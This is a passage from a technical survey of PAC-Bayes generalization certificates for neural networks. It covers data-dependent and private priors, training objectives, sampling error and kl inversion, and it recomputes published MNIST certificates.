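Dziugaite and Roy get a private prior by centring it on a single draw from a Gibbs distribution, where a parameter τ sets how strongly the distribution favours weights with low training loss. If the loss varies over a range Δ, one draw is private with ε = 2τΔ/n, so a prior that fits the data more closely also needs a larger correction.

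Nobody knows how to draw exactly from this distribution for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent that adds random noise at every step. Under certain conditions, the distribution of the network's weights approaches the Gibbs distribution as the number of steps grows. The privacy guarantee they need holds in that limit, but a real training run stops long before it.

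They narrow this gap with a further theorem, which allows a prior centre that is merely close to a private one but adds another term to the KL. To apply it to SGLD, they assume that the number of steps needed to get within any given distance of the Gibbs distribution grows polynomially as the distance shrinks, though they concede in a footnote that it may also grow exponentially with τ. They write that they cannot measure convergence in practice, so they checked whether any bound fell below the test error. None did, but they acknowledge that the bounds may have been loose enough to hide a failure to converge. Their MNIST bounds, the lowest of which was 21%, are therefore valid only if an unverified assumption holds. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose the data split partly to avoid such arguments.

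A 2026 paper, *From Privacy to Generalization*, returns to this approach using DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent that limits each example's influence on every step and adds noise. The privacy guarantee of DP-SGD covers the finite number of steps actually run, so it does not depend on convergence. The paper derives new bounds on the factor e<sup>k</sup> and uses DP-SGD priors to certify networks, whether or not those networks were trained privately.

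### The best possible prior and its share of the data

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, asked which prior would be best if one knew the data distribution. They studied what amounts to the lambda bound with λ fixed in advance and log(1/δ) in place of log(2√n/δ).

This bound is linear in the KL, so the prior that minimizes the average KL also minimizes the average bound. That prior is the posterior averaged over random draws of the training set, which Dziugaite and colleagues call the oracle prior. For any other prior P, the average KL is larger by exactly the KL divergence of the oracle prior from P.

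The oracle prior still leaves some KL, because the trained weights vary from one data set to the next. On average, this KL equals the mutual information between the weights and the data, and no data-free prior can have a lower average. A prior chosen using m of the examples can, because only the variation in the weights that remains once those m are known contributes to its KL. As before, the bound then divides by n − m instead of n. If the split is random, such a prior gives a lower average bound when it reduces the KL per example by more than the smaller divisor increases the log(1/δ) term.

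Dziugaite and colleagues give an example where the bound is vacuous unless the prior depends on some of the data. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples in a single pass, and most of its inputs are pure noise. Even with the oracle prior, the bound is above 1. If the prior may depend on the first 24 examples, the bound is about 0.15. These early examples make such a difference because the step size for example t is 1/t. The variance that an example's noise adds to the final weights is therefore proportional to 1/t², and the first 24 examples account for 98% of the total variance from noise.

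Dziugaite and colleagues approximated the oracle prior, since nobody can compute it for real networks. They trained one network on all the data and another on a first portion of it. Both runs started from the same weights and processed that portion in the same order. They measured the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by the number of examples left for the bound. The best portion was more than 20% for a fully connected network on MNIST, but under 10% for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. It was larger when training used smaller batches. To approximate the oracle prior more closely, they also tried replacing the missing examples in the prior's training run with fresh data. This helped when the portion was small, but made no difference once it reached 40%.

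These portions apply to networks that had already been trained in the ordinary way. When Dziugaite and colleagues instead trained the posterior by minimising the bound, the posterior's error kept falling until the prior's share of the data reached about 90%.

On small data sets, a share that large leaves too few examples for the certificate. The table gives certificates that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported for three of the six data sets they studied. These three have roughly 3,700, 3,000 and 8,200 training examples.

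| Share of data for the prior | Spambase | Bioresponse | Har |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.485 | 0.531 | 0.789 |
| 10% | 0.213 | 0.344 | 0.072 |
| 25% | 0.197 | 0.314 | 0.042 |
| 50% | 0.127 | 0.291 | 0.037 |
| 75% | 0.144 | 0.305 | 0.035 |
| 90% | 0.182 | 0.345 | 0.037 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 10%. On Spambase, a spam-classification dataset, the certificate is much worse at 90% than at 50%, although the test error is about the same (6.2% and 6.5%). A 90% share leaves only about 370 examples for the bound, so K is 0.020 even if the KL is zero, compared with 0.0044 for the 1,840 examples left by an even split. At an empirical risk of 6%, these values give limits of 11.9% and 8.5%. The table may favour the even split somewhat, because the researchers tuned their training settings at 50% and reused them for the other shares.

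### Updating the prior in stages

After a split, the certificate makes no further use of the examples that trained the prior. One remedy is to use each half of the data both to train a prior and to compute a certificate. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) does this for classifiers that vote, following a 2019 method by Zakaria Mhammedi, Peter Grünwald and Benjamin Guedj. Each half provides the voters and the prior for a vote that is evaluated on the other half.

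Wu and colleagues take a different route, which keeps what the data establish about the prior. The prior is itself a stochastic network with a risk of its own. If someone trained it on the first part of the data, starting from a data-free prior, then it is also a posterior relative to that starting point. A PAC-Bayes bound on its risk can therefore use all n examples. Wu and colleagues connect this risk to the final network's risk through the identity

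risk of posterior = (risk of posterior − γ × risk of prior) + γ × risk of prior,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend only on the first part of the data. The last term has a bound from all the data. The difference in brackets, called the excess loss, needs a bound from the second part only.

Wu and colleagues set γ to ½. For one network drawn from the posterior and one from the prior, the excess loss on an example is then −½ if only the prior's network errs, 0 if neither errs, ½ if both err, and 1 if only the posterior's network errs. Binary kl is loose for a quantity with four values, so they write the excess loss as −½ plus half the sum of three binary variables and apply a PAC-Bayes-kl bound to each.

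The same step can be repeated. Wu and colleagues used eight stages on MNIST, splitting the 60,000 images into parts of 469, 469, 937, 1,875, 3,750, 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000. The posterior of each stage becomes the prior of the next, and the bound for a stage uses that stage's images and all later ones. The first stage trains on 469 images, but its bound uses all 60,000 and equals 0.612. Later stages lower the bound to 0.421, 0.336, 0.267, 0.217, 0.185, 0.166 and 0.158. The last value is the excess-loss bound of 0.074 plus half of the previous stage's bound, up to rounding. Seven halvings reduce the contribution of the first bound to 0.005, so its high value hardly affects the result. The KL between successive stages falls from about 1,800 nats at the second stage to about 18 at the last.

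The recursive method's final test error on MNIST was 9.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format, its bound was 0.242 and its test error 19.2%. A data-free prior gave bounds of 0.457 on MNIST and 0.464 on Fashion-MNIST, and an ordinary learnt prior gave 0.408 and 0.440. The next-best method combined a learnt prior with an excess loss relative to one fixed network, and gave bounds of 0.192 and 0.342. The recursive method needed several stages to produce tighter bounds than this. With two stages, its MNIST bound was 0.321.

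Wu and colleagues' comparison with the ordinary learnt prior shows that recursion helps when every stage trains on a PAC-Bayes bound, but it leaves open whether recursion would improve a prior that is already good. They trained the ordinary prior by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, which kept it close to random weights, and the resulting network had a test error of 37% on MNIST. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained their prior by ordinary gradient descent with dropout and obtained a 2.8% certificate for a similar fully connected network, far below the recursive method's 15.8%. Wu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the gain from recursion would be smaller for such a prior, because excess losses are easier to bound than plain losses only when the network's risk is not close to zero.

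## Training the network and computing its certificate

After choosing a prior, a researcher trains the posterior by minimising a bound and then computes the certificate, which is the number she reports. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train with the quadratic bound on a smooth substitute for the error rate, but they compute the certificate by kl inversion on the error rate itself.

### A smooth loss between 0 and 1

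Gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. For the 0-1 loss, this derivative is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every predicted label unchanged, and it is undefined where a label flips. Averaging over random weights makes the error rate a smooth function of the posterior's means and standard deviations. But the usual training method differentiates the loss of one sampled network at a time, and that derivative is still zero.

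Classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The network's last layer produces a score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss grows without limit as this probability approaches zero, but the PAC-Bayes-kl bound covers only losses between 0 and 1.

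The remedy has two steps. The first, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues take from Dziugaite and Roy's 2018 paper, is to replace any probability below a floor, p_min, with the floor itself. The loss then can't exceed log(1/p_min). The second step is to divide by that maximum:

bounded cross-entropy = −log(max(probability of the correct class, p_min)) / log(1/p_min).

The 2021 paper uses a floor of 0.00001, so the divisor is 11.5. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.009, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.06, a probability of 0.01 gives 0.4, and any probability at or below the floor gives 1.

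An example below the floor has a constant loss, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. With a floor of 0.00001, this affects only examples that the network gets confidently wrong. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that floors above 0.01 distorted the loss and led to a higher training loss.

Rescaling also weakens the link between cross-entropy and the error rate. Ordinary cross-entropy is never smaller than the probability of a mistake when one draws the label at random from the softmax probabilities, because −log x is at least 1 − x. This no longer holds after division by 11.5. If the network predicts the wrong label, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the bounded loss is at least 0.06. The error rate can therefore be up to 16.6 times the bounded cross-entropy. In the paper's main MNIST run with a data-free prior, the empirical error rate was 0.0951 and the empirical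 bounded cross-entropy was 0.0277. Because a guarantee on the training loss gives only a weak guarantee on the error rate, the error rate needs its own certificate.

### The objective and its changing penalty

Write c for the average bounded cross-entropy of the stochastic network on the training examples. The quadratic objective is the quadratic bound with c in place of the error rate:

f = (√(c + K/2) + √(K/2))², where K is the complexity term.

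With the best λ in the lambda bound, the weight on K relative to c is 1/λ = ½(√(2c/K + 1) + 1). This weight changes a great deal during training. An untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has a bounded cross-entropy of 0.2. With 60,000 examples, δ = 0.025 and a KL of zero, K is 0.00016 and the weight is about 25. By the end of the data-free run, K had grown to 0.138 and c had fallen to 0.028, which gives a weight of 1.09.

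The heavy initial penalty may explain one way training can fail. García-Pérez and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a version of the quadratic objective and a data-free prior. The posterior stayed at its random starting point, so the final KL was zero and the certificate was above 90%. A slightly smaller network did move away from the prior under the same objective.

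### One training step

Each weight has two trainable numbers, a mean μ and a number ρ that determines the standard deviation through σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)). This formula keeps σ positive whatever gradient descent does to ρ. For an initial standard deviation of 0.05, ρ starts at log(exp(0.05) − 1), or about −2.97. pacbb's *PAC Bayes Bounds Framework*, an open-source toolkit for such experiments, uses the same conversion.

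The posterior is a diagonal Gaussian, meaning that the weights vary independently of each other. Training starts with μ and ρ at the prior's values and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number V for every weight.
2. Set each weight to W = μ + log(1 + exp(ρ))·V.
3. Run the network with weights W on a batch of examples, and combine its bounded cross-entropy with the KL to get f.
4. Take a gradient step on μ and ρ.

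Writing W in this way makes the gradient easy to compute. One can't differentiate a random draw, but V comes from a fixed distribution that does not depend on μ or ρ, so once V is known W is an ordinary function of both. By the chain rule,

gradient for μ = ∂f/∂W + ∂f/∂μ,

gradient for ρ = ∂f/∂W · V/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.

The first term in each line comes from the loss, and ordinary backpropagation computes ∂f/∂W. The second comes from the KL, which depends directly on μ and ρ. Both lines use the same ∂f/∂W, so a step takes at most about twice as much computation as a step of ordinary training. The network also has twice as many parameters to store.

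The means adapt much faster than the standard deviations. For example, if a weight has μ = 0.07 and σ = 0.05, and V is 1.5, the sampled weight is 0.145. If ∂f/∂W is 2, the loss contributes 2 to the gradient for μ but only 0.146 to the gradient for ρ, because 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)) equals 1 − exp(−σ), which is close to σ when σ is small. At a learning rate of 0.005, and ignoring the KL terms, μ falls by 0.01 and σ by less than 0.0001.

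Averaged over many draws, the loss term for ρ measures how sharply the loss curves around μ. If the loss rises on both sides of μ, the slope tends to have the same sign as V, so their product is positive on average and gradient descent narrows the distribution. If the loss is flat, the product averages to zero and the KL term keeps σ near its prior value. In one of the 2021 runs on MNIST, every standard deviation started at 0.05, and training reduced those in the input and output layers most.

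For a prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the derivative of the KL is (μ − μ₀)/σ₀² with respect to μ and σ/σ₀² − 1/σ with respect to σ. Both are zero at the start of training, when the posterior equals the prior, so the first step depends only on the loss. After that, the KL pulls each weight's mean back towards its starting value in proportion to how far it has moved.

The stochastic gradient of the quadratic objective is biased. Averaging over batches and weight draws gives an unbiased estimate of the loss, but the objective contains a square root of the loss, and the average of a square root differs from the square root of the average. The square-root objective and the lambda objective at a fixed λ are linear in the loss, so their gradients are unbiased. The bias can't invalidate a certificate, because certificates hold for any posterior.

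Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tried Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians, for both the prior and the posterior. They saw no consistent difference in certificates or test errors.

### Settings that worked

The 2021 experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum on standardised inputs, without data augmentation, batch normalisation or a learning-rate schedule. The table lists the main settings.

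| Setting | Values | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | Training diverged above 0.01 and converged slowly below 0.005 |
| Momentum | 0.95, 0.99 | The best value for the prior could differ from the best for the posterior |
| Prior standard deviation | Seven values from 0.005 to 0.1 | The same for every weight in a run |
| Probability floor | 0.00001 | Worked well; floors above 0.01 distorted the loss |
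| Dropout | 0 to 0.3, for a learnt prior only | Kept the prior from overfitting |
| Batch size | 250 | The same in all runs |
| Epochs | 100 each for prior and posterior | Training had converged by about 70 |

On MNIST, 100 epochs at this batch size are 24,000 gradient steps.

To choose among the combinations, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues computed the certificate on the error rate for each run and kept the run with the lowest. They had first tested this criterion in more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training set. The certificate rose and fell with the stochastic network's test error, most closely among the accurate networks. It followed the test error of the network at the posterior's mean less closely, and the bound does not cover that network. Selecting by certificate needs no validation set, whereas the ordinary networks they trained for comparison required holding out 2,400 MNIST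 images.

### Bayes by Backprop and KL attenuation

The sampling and gradient steps come from Bayes by Backprop, a method that Charles Blundell and co-authors published in 2015. It minimises

average loss + η·KL/n,

where η is a number that the user chooses. Its derivation is Bayesian. Suppose one wants the Gaussian that is closest, in KL divergence, to the true Bayesian posterior. That Gaussian minimises the total negative log-likelihood of the data plus the KL from the prior. For a classifier the negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy, so dividing by n gives the formula with η = 1. Blundell and co-authors treated η as adjustable and picked it with a validation set. A smaller η lets the posterior move further from the prior.

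At the end of the data-free run, the quadratic objective gave the KL penalty a weight of 1.09 relative to a cross-entropy divided by 11.5. Relative to ordinary cross-entropy, that is about 12.6 times the weight the Bayesian formula gives it. This heavier penalty is one reason networks trained on PAC-Bayes bounds with data-free priors are less accurate.

Bayes by Backprop gives no certificate, because its objective is not an upper bound on the risk. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore computed one for the posterior after training. For the fully connected MNIST network with a data-free prior, the certificate was 55.2%, against 31.6% with the quadratic objective, although the test error was only 2.9%. They tried values of η from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the largest always gave the lowest certificate.

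The same coefficient can be used in a PAC-Bayes objective, where the practice is known as KL attenuation. Fortuin Lab's *core.objective.FQuadObjective*, a public implementation of the quadratic objective, multiplies the KL by this coefficient but does not scale the log(2√n/δ) term. The code computes the original objective when the coefficient is 1, but the result is no longer a bound when the coefficient is smaller.

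Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested attenuation on a small convolutional network, with a coefficient that their text gives as 0.0001 and their table as 0.001. These are the results for the quadratic objective on MNIST:

| Prior | Training | KL/n | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free | Original objective | 0.1039 | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Data-free | KL attenuation | 0.2174 | 3.1% | 28.2% |
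| Learnt | Original objective | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Learnt | KL attenuation | 0.0104 | 1.0% | 3.0% |

With a data-free prior, attenuation improved accuracy but worsened the certificate. It lowered the empirical error from 0.0535 to 0.0330 and raised KL/n by 0.11. Near the original solution, a small increase in K raises the certificate 0.63 times as much as an equal increase in the empirical error. At that rate, KL/n could have grown by only about 0.03 before the certificate got worse. With a learnt prior, attenuation almost doubled the certificate and hardly changed the test error.

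The certificate has to use the full KL. Leaving a coefficient of 0.001 in the formula for K would give the data-free network in the second row an apparent certificate of 3.8%. No theorem supports that figure, but it looks believable because it is above the network's test error of 3.1%.

A milder coefficient can improve a certificate, and García-Pérez and colleagues explain why by comparing gradients. The gradient of every objective discussed here is a weighted sum of the gradients of the loss and K, and only the ratio of the two weights affects its direction. Relaxing the bound moves this ratio away from its value in the ideal objective, and replacing the error rate with bounded cross-entropy changes it again. For any minimum of the ideal objective, some coefficient on the KL corrects the ratio at that point, so the relaxed objective has a stationary point there too. The coefficient need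 not be below 1, so they prefer the name "KL modulating".

Their experiments are consistent with this. For a fully connected MNIST network with a data-free prior, three objectives gave certificates between 33.5% and 42.5% when trained on bounded cross-entropy without a coefficient. With a tuned coefficient, all three reached 31.5%. However, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained 31.6% for a network of the same size without the coefficient, by choosing the learning rate, momentum and prior scale according to the certificate on the error rate. Careful selection of the other settings seems to give much of the improvement that the coefficient gives.

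### Estimating the empirical risk by sampling

The empirical risk p of a stochastic network is an average over the posterior distribution of its weights. No practical formula gives this average for a neural network, so one has to estimate it by sampling. A valid certificate must allow for the sampling error.

John Langford and Rich Caruana used the standard method in 2001. Draw m weight vectors from the posterior, measure the error rate of each network on the n examples in the bound, and call the average p̂. The draws are independent, so except with probability δ′,

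kl(p̂‖p) ≤ log(2/δ′)/m.

This has the same form as the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, and the same inversion gives an upper limit on p. It has no KL term because one fixes the posterior before drawing the samples. A second inversion then takes this upper limit in place of p, together with K, and returns the certificate:

certificate = invert(invert(p̂, log(2/δ′)/m), K).

Replacing p with an upper limit is safe because the result of the inversion increases with its first argument.

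Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used m = 150,000, δ = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.01. The certificate can fail if either inequality fails, so the two probabilities add up to 0.035, and the confidence level is 96.5%. Making either probability smaller loosens the certificate. Offsetting this takes more labelled examples for δ, which concerns the draw of the data set, but only more computing time for δ′, which concerns random numbers that a computer generates.

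Sampling too few networks makes the certificate noticeably looser. Suppose the sampled error rate is 0.0926 and K is 0.1385, close to the values for the data-free network on MNIST. With δ′ = 0.01 and m = 1,000 sampled networks, the first inversion raises 0.0926 to 0.125, and the certificate is 35.7%. The certificate falls to 32.6% with m = 10,000 and to 31.5% with m = 150,000. Knowing p exactly would lower it only to about 31.2%.

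Hadiji's university teaching notebook, *TP6 : PAC-Bayes*, samples 200 networks with an average training error of 0.038, but enters m = 1,000,000 in the formula instead of m = 200. In a code comment, Hadiji describes this as cheating to see whether the bound has a chance of being good. The resulting bound is 4.85%. With m = 200, the first inversion alone would raise 0.038 to 0.094.

This method requires nine billion predictions if each of 150,000 networks classifies all 60,000 training images. *A Note on the Efficient Evaluation of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Biggs, 2022) presents a general alternative that reduces the computation by a factor on the order of the data set's size. One simple way to achieve such a saving is to pair each sampled network with one randomly chosen training example. Each network then errs on its example with probability p, and these errors are independent given the data set.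 The inequality for p̂ therefore still applies in the same form, with 150,000 predictions instead of nine billion.

### Inverting the binary kl

Bisection starts with the interval from p to 1, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the largest q for which kl(p‖q) is within a given budget. In Python:

```python
from math import log

def kl(p, q):
    first = p * log(p / q) if p > 0 else 0.0
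    return first + (1 - p) * log((1 - p) / (1 - q))

def invert(p, budget):
    if p >= 1:
        return 1.0
    low, high = p, 1.0
    for _ in range(40):
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if kl(p, mid) > budget:
            high = mid
        else:
            low = mid
    return high
```

For p = 0.0951 and a budget of 0.1385, the first midpoint is 0.548. The binary kl there is 0.461, which is too large, so the upper end moves down to 0.548. The next midpoint, 0.321, has a kl of 0.1445, so it is still slightly too high. The third, 0.208, is too low, so the answer lies between 0.208 and 0.321. After 40 halvings the interval is narrower than a trillionth. The routine returns the upper end so that stopping early can't make the limit too small.

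Hadiji's notebook instead uses Newton's method, starting from the square-root bound, and converges in a few steps. Because the square-root bound is never below the exact limit and kl(p‖q) is convex in q, each Newton step in exact arithmetic moves down towards the limit without passing it. However, the routine returns 1 whenever the square-root bound is 1 or more, even if the exact limit is lower. For p = 0.5 and a budget of 0.6, the square-root bound is 1.05, so the routine returns 1, while bisection gives 0.918.

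### Recomputing two published certificates

The certificate for the data-free fully connected network on MNIST is easy to check. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report an empirical error of 0.0951 and a KL/n of 0.1383, where n is 60,000. The confidence term is log(2√60,000/0.025)/60,000, or 0.00016, so K, their sum, is 0.1385. `invert(0.0951, 0.1385)` gives 0.3155, the value in the paper. Adding an allowance for sampling error to 0.0951 before inverting would raise the certificate to 0.319. This suggests that 0.0951 already includes the allowance, in which case the sampled average was about 0.0926, close to the test error of 0.0921.

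On the same inputs, the explicit bounds give

square-root bound: 0.0951 + √(0.1385/2) = 0.358,

quadratic bound: (√(0.0951 + 0.1385/2) + √(0.1385/2))² = 0.447.

All three limits are valid, but someone who trained with the quadratic objective and then reported the quadratic bound would claim 44.7% when the same evidence supports 31.6%. The quadratic bound is even worse than the square-root bound here, because its value is above 1/4. A relaxation has no place in the final report, because inversion takes a fraction of a second and never gives a larger limit. (One can also take gradients through the exact bound, which removes the need for a relaxation in training as well.)

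The certificate for the corresponding network with a learnt prior is harder to reproduce. The reported empirical error is 0.0204, KL/n is 0.0010, and the certificate is 0.0279. The prior was trained on half of the data, so the bound should use the other 30,000 examples. With n = 30,000, the confidence term is 0.00032 and the inversion gives 0.0285. With n = 60,000, these values are 0.00016 and 0.0280. Rounding in the printed inputs can shift the inversion results by about 0.0002, which is enough to reconcile 0.0280 with the printed 0.0279, but not 0.0285.

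The convolutional network with a learnt prior shows the same pattern. An empirical error of 0.0127 and a KL/n of 0.0001 give a certificate of 0.0162 with 30,000 examples and 0.0154 with 60,000, and the published value is 0.0155. These results suggest that the published certificates for learnt priors used 60,000 in the confidence term, even though the paper describes a bound on the remaining examples and one of its footnotes divides by 30,000.

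The size of the effect depends on which n the KL/n column uses. If the column also divides by 60,000, the KL of the fully connected network is about 60 nats rather than 30. Dividing 60 nats and the confidence term by the correct 30,000 gives a certificate of about 3.2% instead of 2.8%. If the column already divides by 30,000, the corrected certificate is 2.85%. Both values are close to the 2.0% test error, but the gap between certificate and test error could be nearly 50% larger than published.

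### Checking someone else's certificate

A reader who has the empirical risk, the KL, n and δ can repeat this calculation in a minute. Before trusting the answer, it is worth checking these points:

- **Which loss does the certificate cover?** The data-free network above has a certificate of 0.203 for bounded cross-entropy and 0.316 for the error rate. Only the second limits how often it is wrong. Cross-entropy certificates also depend on the floor, so they are comparable between papers only if the floors match.
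- **Which n does the formula use?** It should be the number of examples that had no influence on the prior. The empirical risk should be an average over those examples alone, and the same n should divide both the KL and the confidence term. The KL should be the full divergence, without any attenuation coefficient left over from training.
- **Which data did the prior see?** Examples that someone used to stop the prior's training early, or to choose its dropout rate, count as seen. So do any that were in a pretrained network's training set. If the researchers tried several priors on the bound's examples and kept the best, K needs the union-bound correction.
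- **What is the total probability of failure?** It includes δ′ as well as δ, and the calculation should use the number of networks actually sampled. A paper with 20 certificates, each at 96.5% confidence, does not give 96.5% confidence that all 20 hold.
- **Which predictor will people use?** The certificate of 0.316 applies to a network that draws new weights for every prediction, which had a test error of 9.2%. The network at the posterior's mean had a test error of 5.6%, and a majority vote of 100 sampled networks had 5.7%. Both did better, but the 0.316 is not a guarantee for either of them.

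## What the bounds have come to on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2017, the lowest error rate that Dziugaite and Roy could guarantee for a large network was 16.1%, on a two-class version of MNIST. By 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had certified error rates of at most 1.55% on all ten digits and 16.67% on CIFAR-10. Most of this progress came from learnt priors, and rather little from the quadratic bound.

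### Two hidden units and a hundred examples

In 2001, Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with only two hidden units on two small problems. One was synthetic, with 100 training examples and 25 inputs, only one of which carried information about the label. The other used 200 examples from ADULT, a collection of census records. Networks this small can still overfit so few examples.

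Their posterior came from a sensitivity analysis. They trained an ordinary network, then added Gaussian noise to one weight at a time and searched for the variance at which training accuracy fell by a fixed amount (5 percentage points on the synthetic problem and 1 on ADULT). Adding noise to all the weights at once lowers accuracy more, so they rescaled all the variances by a common factor until the total drop was only that amount. The prior was a Gaussian centred on zero, and a union bound let them choose its width after seeing the data.

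The resulting bounds were two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best available bound for ordinary networks. On the synthetic problem, that older bound was above 100, and any bound above 1 is vacuous. The noise also did less harm than expected. On ADULT, it raised the error on new data by about half a point, half as much as it raised the error on the training data.

Langford and Caruana also asked whether they could use the bound to decide when to stop training. On both problems the bound was lowest after the network had processed about 12,000 examples, counting repeats. The true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic problem and about 18,000 on ADULT. They concluded that the bound "weakly predicts" the best stopping point, which seems too generous, since the bound gave the same stopping point for both problems.

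The sensitivity analysis does not carry over to large networks. Dziugaite and Roy explain that a single weight in such a network often barely affects the training error, so adding noise to one weight at a time can't show which weights matter.

### Two-class MNIST in 2017

Dziugaite and Roy therefore used gradient descent to find the posterior. They merged the ten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, so guessing gives an error of 50%. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on 55,000 images, they started from the trained weights and took 200,000 further steps to minimise the square-root bound. These steps adjusted the posterior's means and variances, as well as the prior's variance, which they accounted for with a union bound. The prior's centre stayed at the random initial weights. They computed the final bounds by kl inversion, and each holds with 96.5% confidence.

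| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, ordinary network | Test error, stochastic network | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
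| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |

The bounds cover the stochastic networks, so the test error to compare with the 16.1% bound is 3.4%. The bound is nearly five times that error. The 1.8% is the test error of the ordinary network before the second phase of training, and the bound does not cover that network.

The bound grew slowly with network size, from 17.0% for the smallest network to 22.3% for the largest, which had seven times as many parameters. Random labels had a far larger effect. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the 600-unit network on them, its KL rose to 201,131 nats, about 39 times the value for true labels, and the bound became vacuous.

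Switching to the quadratic bound would have changed little here. The 600-unit stochastic network had an empirical error of 2.8% and a K of about 0.094, which give a square-root bound of 24.5% and a quadratic bound of 24.1%. The two values are similar because both are close to 25%, where the bounds cross. The quadratic bound has a clearer advantage when K is smaller.

### Ten-class MNIST with a private prior

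A year later, Dziugaite and Roy moved to all ten digits and to a prior that a nearly private algorithm had trained on the full data set. The network had two hidden layers of 600 units, and the training set had 50,000 images. The posterior was also a Gibbs distribution, and a larger τ made it fit the training data more closely.

| τ for the posterior | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% |
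| 30,000 | 7% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% |

At τ = 300,000 the bound was vacuous. Users of this method had to choose between a fairly tight guarantee for a poor classifier and a loose guarantee for a better one. Even the better classifier made more errors than a fully connected network normally makes on MNIST.

Most of the looseness in Dziugaite and Roy's bounds came from the KL term. For a Gibbs posterior, this term depends on an average over the prior that nobody can compute exactly, so they estimated an upper limit on the term from 100,000 networks drawn from the prior. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, such draws almost never land near a network with very low loss. The estimate is therefore far too high, and it gets worse as τ grows, so the true bounds may have been much lower than the published ones. The privacy correction added only about 0.014 to the right-hand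 side of the bound, because they trained the prior with τ = 1,000 and a cross-entropy that ranged over about 4 units, which made ε equal to 2 × 1,000 × 4/50,000 = 0.16.

Dziugaite and Roy evaluated a 2013 bound by Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor for comparison. It was 26% at τ = 3,000 and vacuous at the larger values of τ. That bound replaces the KL with an expression in τ and the number of examples, so it has the same value for true and random labels. It must therefore become vacuous once τ is large enough for the network to fit random labels, however well the network does on true ones.

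### Four objectives on MNIST

In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the same fully connected architecture and a small four-layer convolutional network on the standard 60,000 images. They compared the quadratic, lambda and square-root objectives with Bayes by Backprop. Each cell of the table gives the certificate on the error rate, with the stochastic network's test error in brackets. All the networks had Gaussian weights, and the learnt priors used half of the data.

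| Objective | Fully connected, data-free prior | Convolutional, data-free prior | Fully connected, learnt prior | Convolutional, learnt prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 31.55% (9.21%) | 21.65% (5.13%) | 2.79% (2.02%) | 1.55% (1.04%) |
| Lambda | 32.75% (7.32%) | 22.02% (3.97%) | 3.54% (1.96%) | 1.86% (1.06%) |
| Square-root | 33.04% (14.11%) | 22.77% (8.69%) | 2.84% (2.30%) | 1.66% (1.23%) |
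| Bayes by Backprop | 55.16% (2.93%) | 36.45% (1.54%) | 9.68% (1.79%) | 5.38% (1.04%) |

The quadratic objective has the lowest certificate in every column, but it never beats the other two PAC-Bayes objectives by more than 1.5 points. The choice of prior matters much more, changing the certificate by almost 29 points for the fully connected network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compare their 2.79% with the 21% from 2018 for a network of the same shape, and describe the improvement as an order of magnitude. The square-root objective, which is essentially the one from 2017, reaches 2.84% with the same prior and training procedure, so the choice of inequality accounts for only 0.05 points of the improvement. They acknowledge that their training strategy contributed to the improvement, and judging by these numbers, it accounts for nearly all of it.

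The data-free results from 2017 and 2021 are not directly comparable, so they don't show whether the bounds improved. The 2017 certificate of 16.1% is for a task with two classes, on which an untrained network gets half the digits wrong. The 2021 certificate of 31.55% is for ten classes, where an untrained network gets about 88% wrong. No experiment in these papers runs both methods on the same task with data-free priors.

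Once the prior was learnt, training the posterior hardly changed the accuracy on MNIST. The network at the prior's centre had a test error of 2.02% when fully connected and 1.04% when convolutional. After 100 epochs with the quadratic objective, the stochastic networks had the same test errors. These certificates are in effect guarantees for an ordinary network trained on 30,000 images, with some noise added to its weights, so a bound from held-out data might do just as well. The values in the last two columns are slightly too low if, as the recomputation in the previous section suggests, the confidence term used 60,000 examples instead of 30,000.

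Ordinary training on the full data set, with a validation set for tuning, gave test errors of 1.52% and 0.92%. The certified networks trained with the quadratic objective and a learnt prior had test errors within half a percentage point of these.

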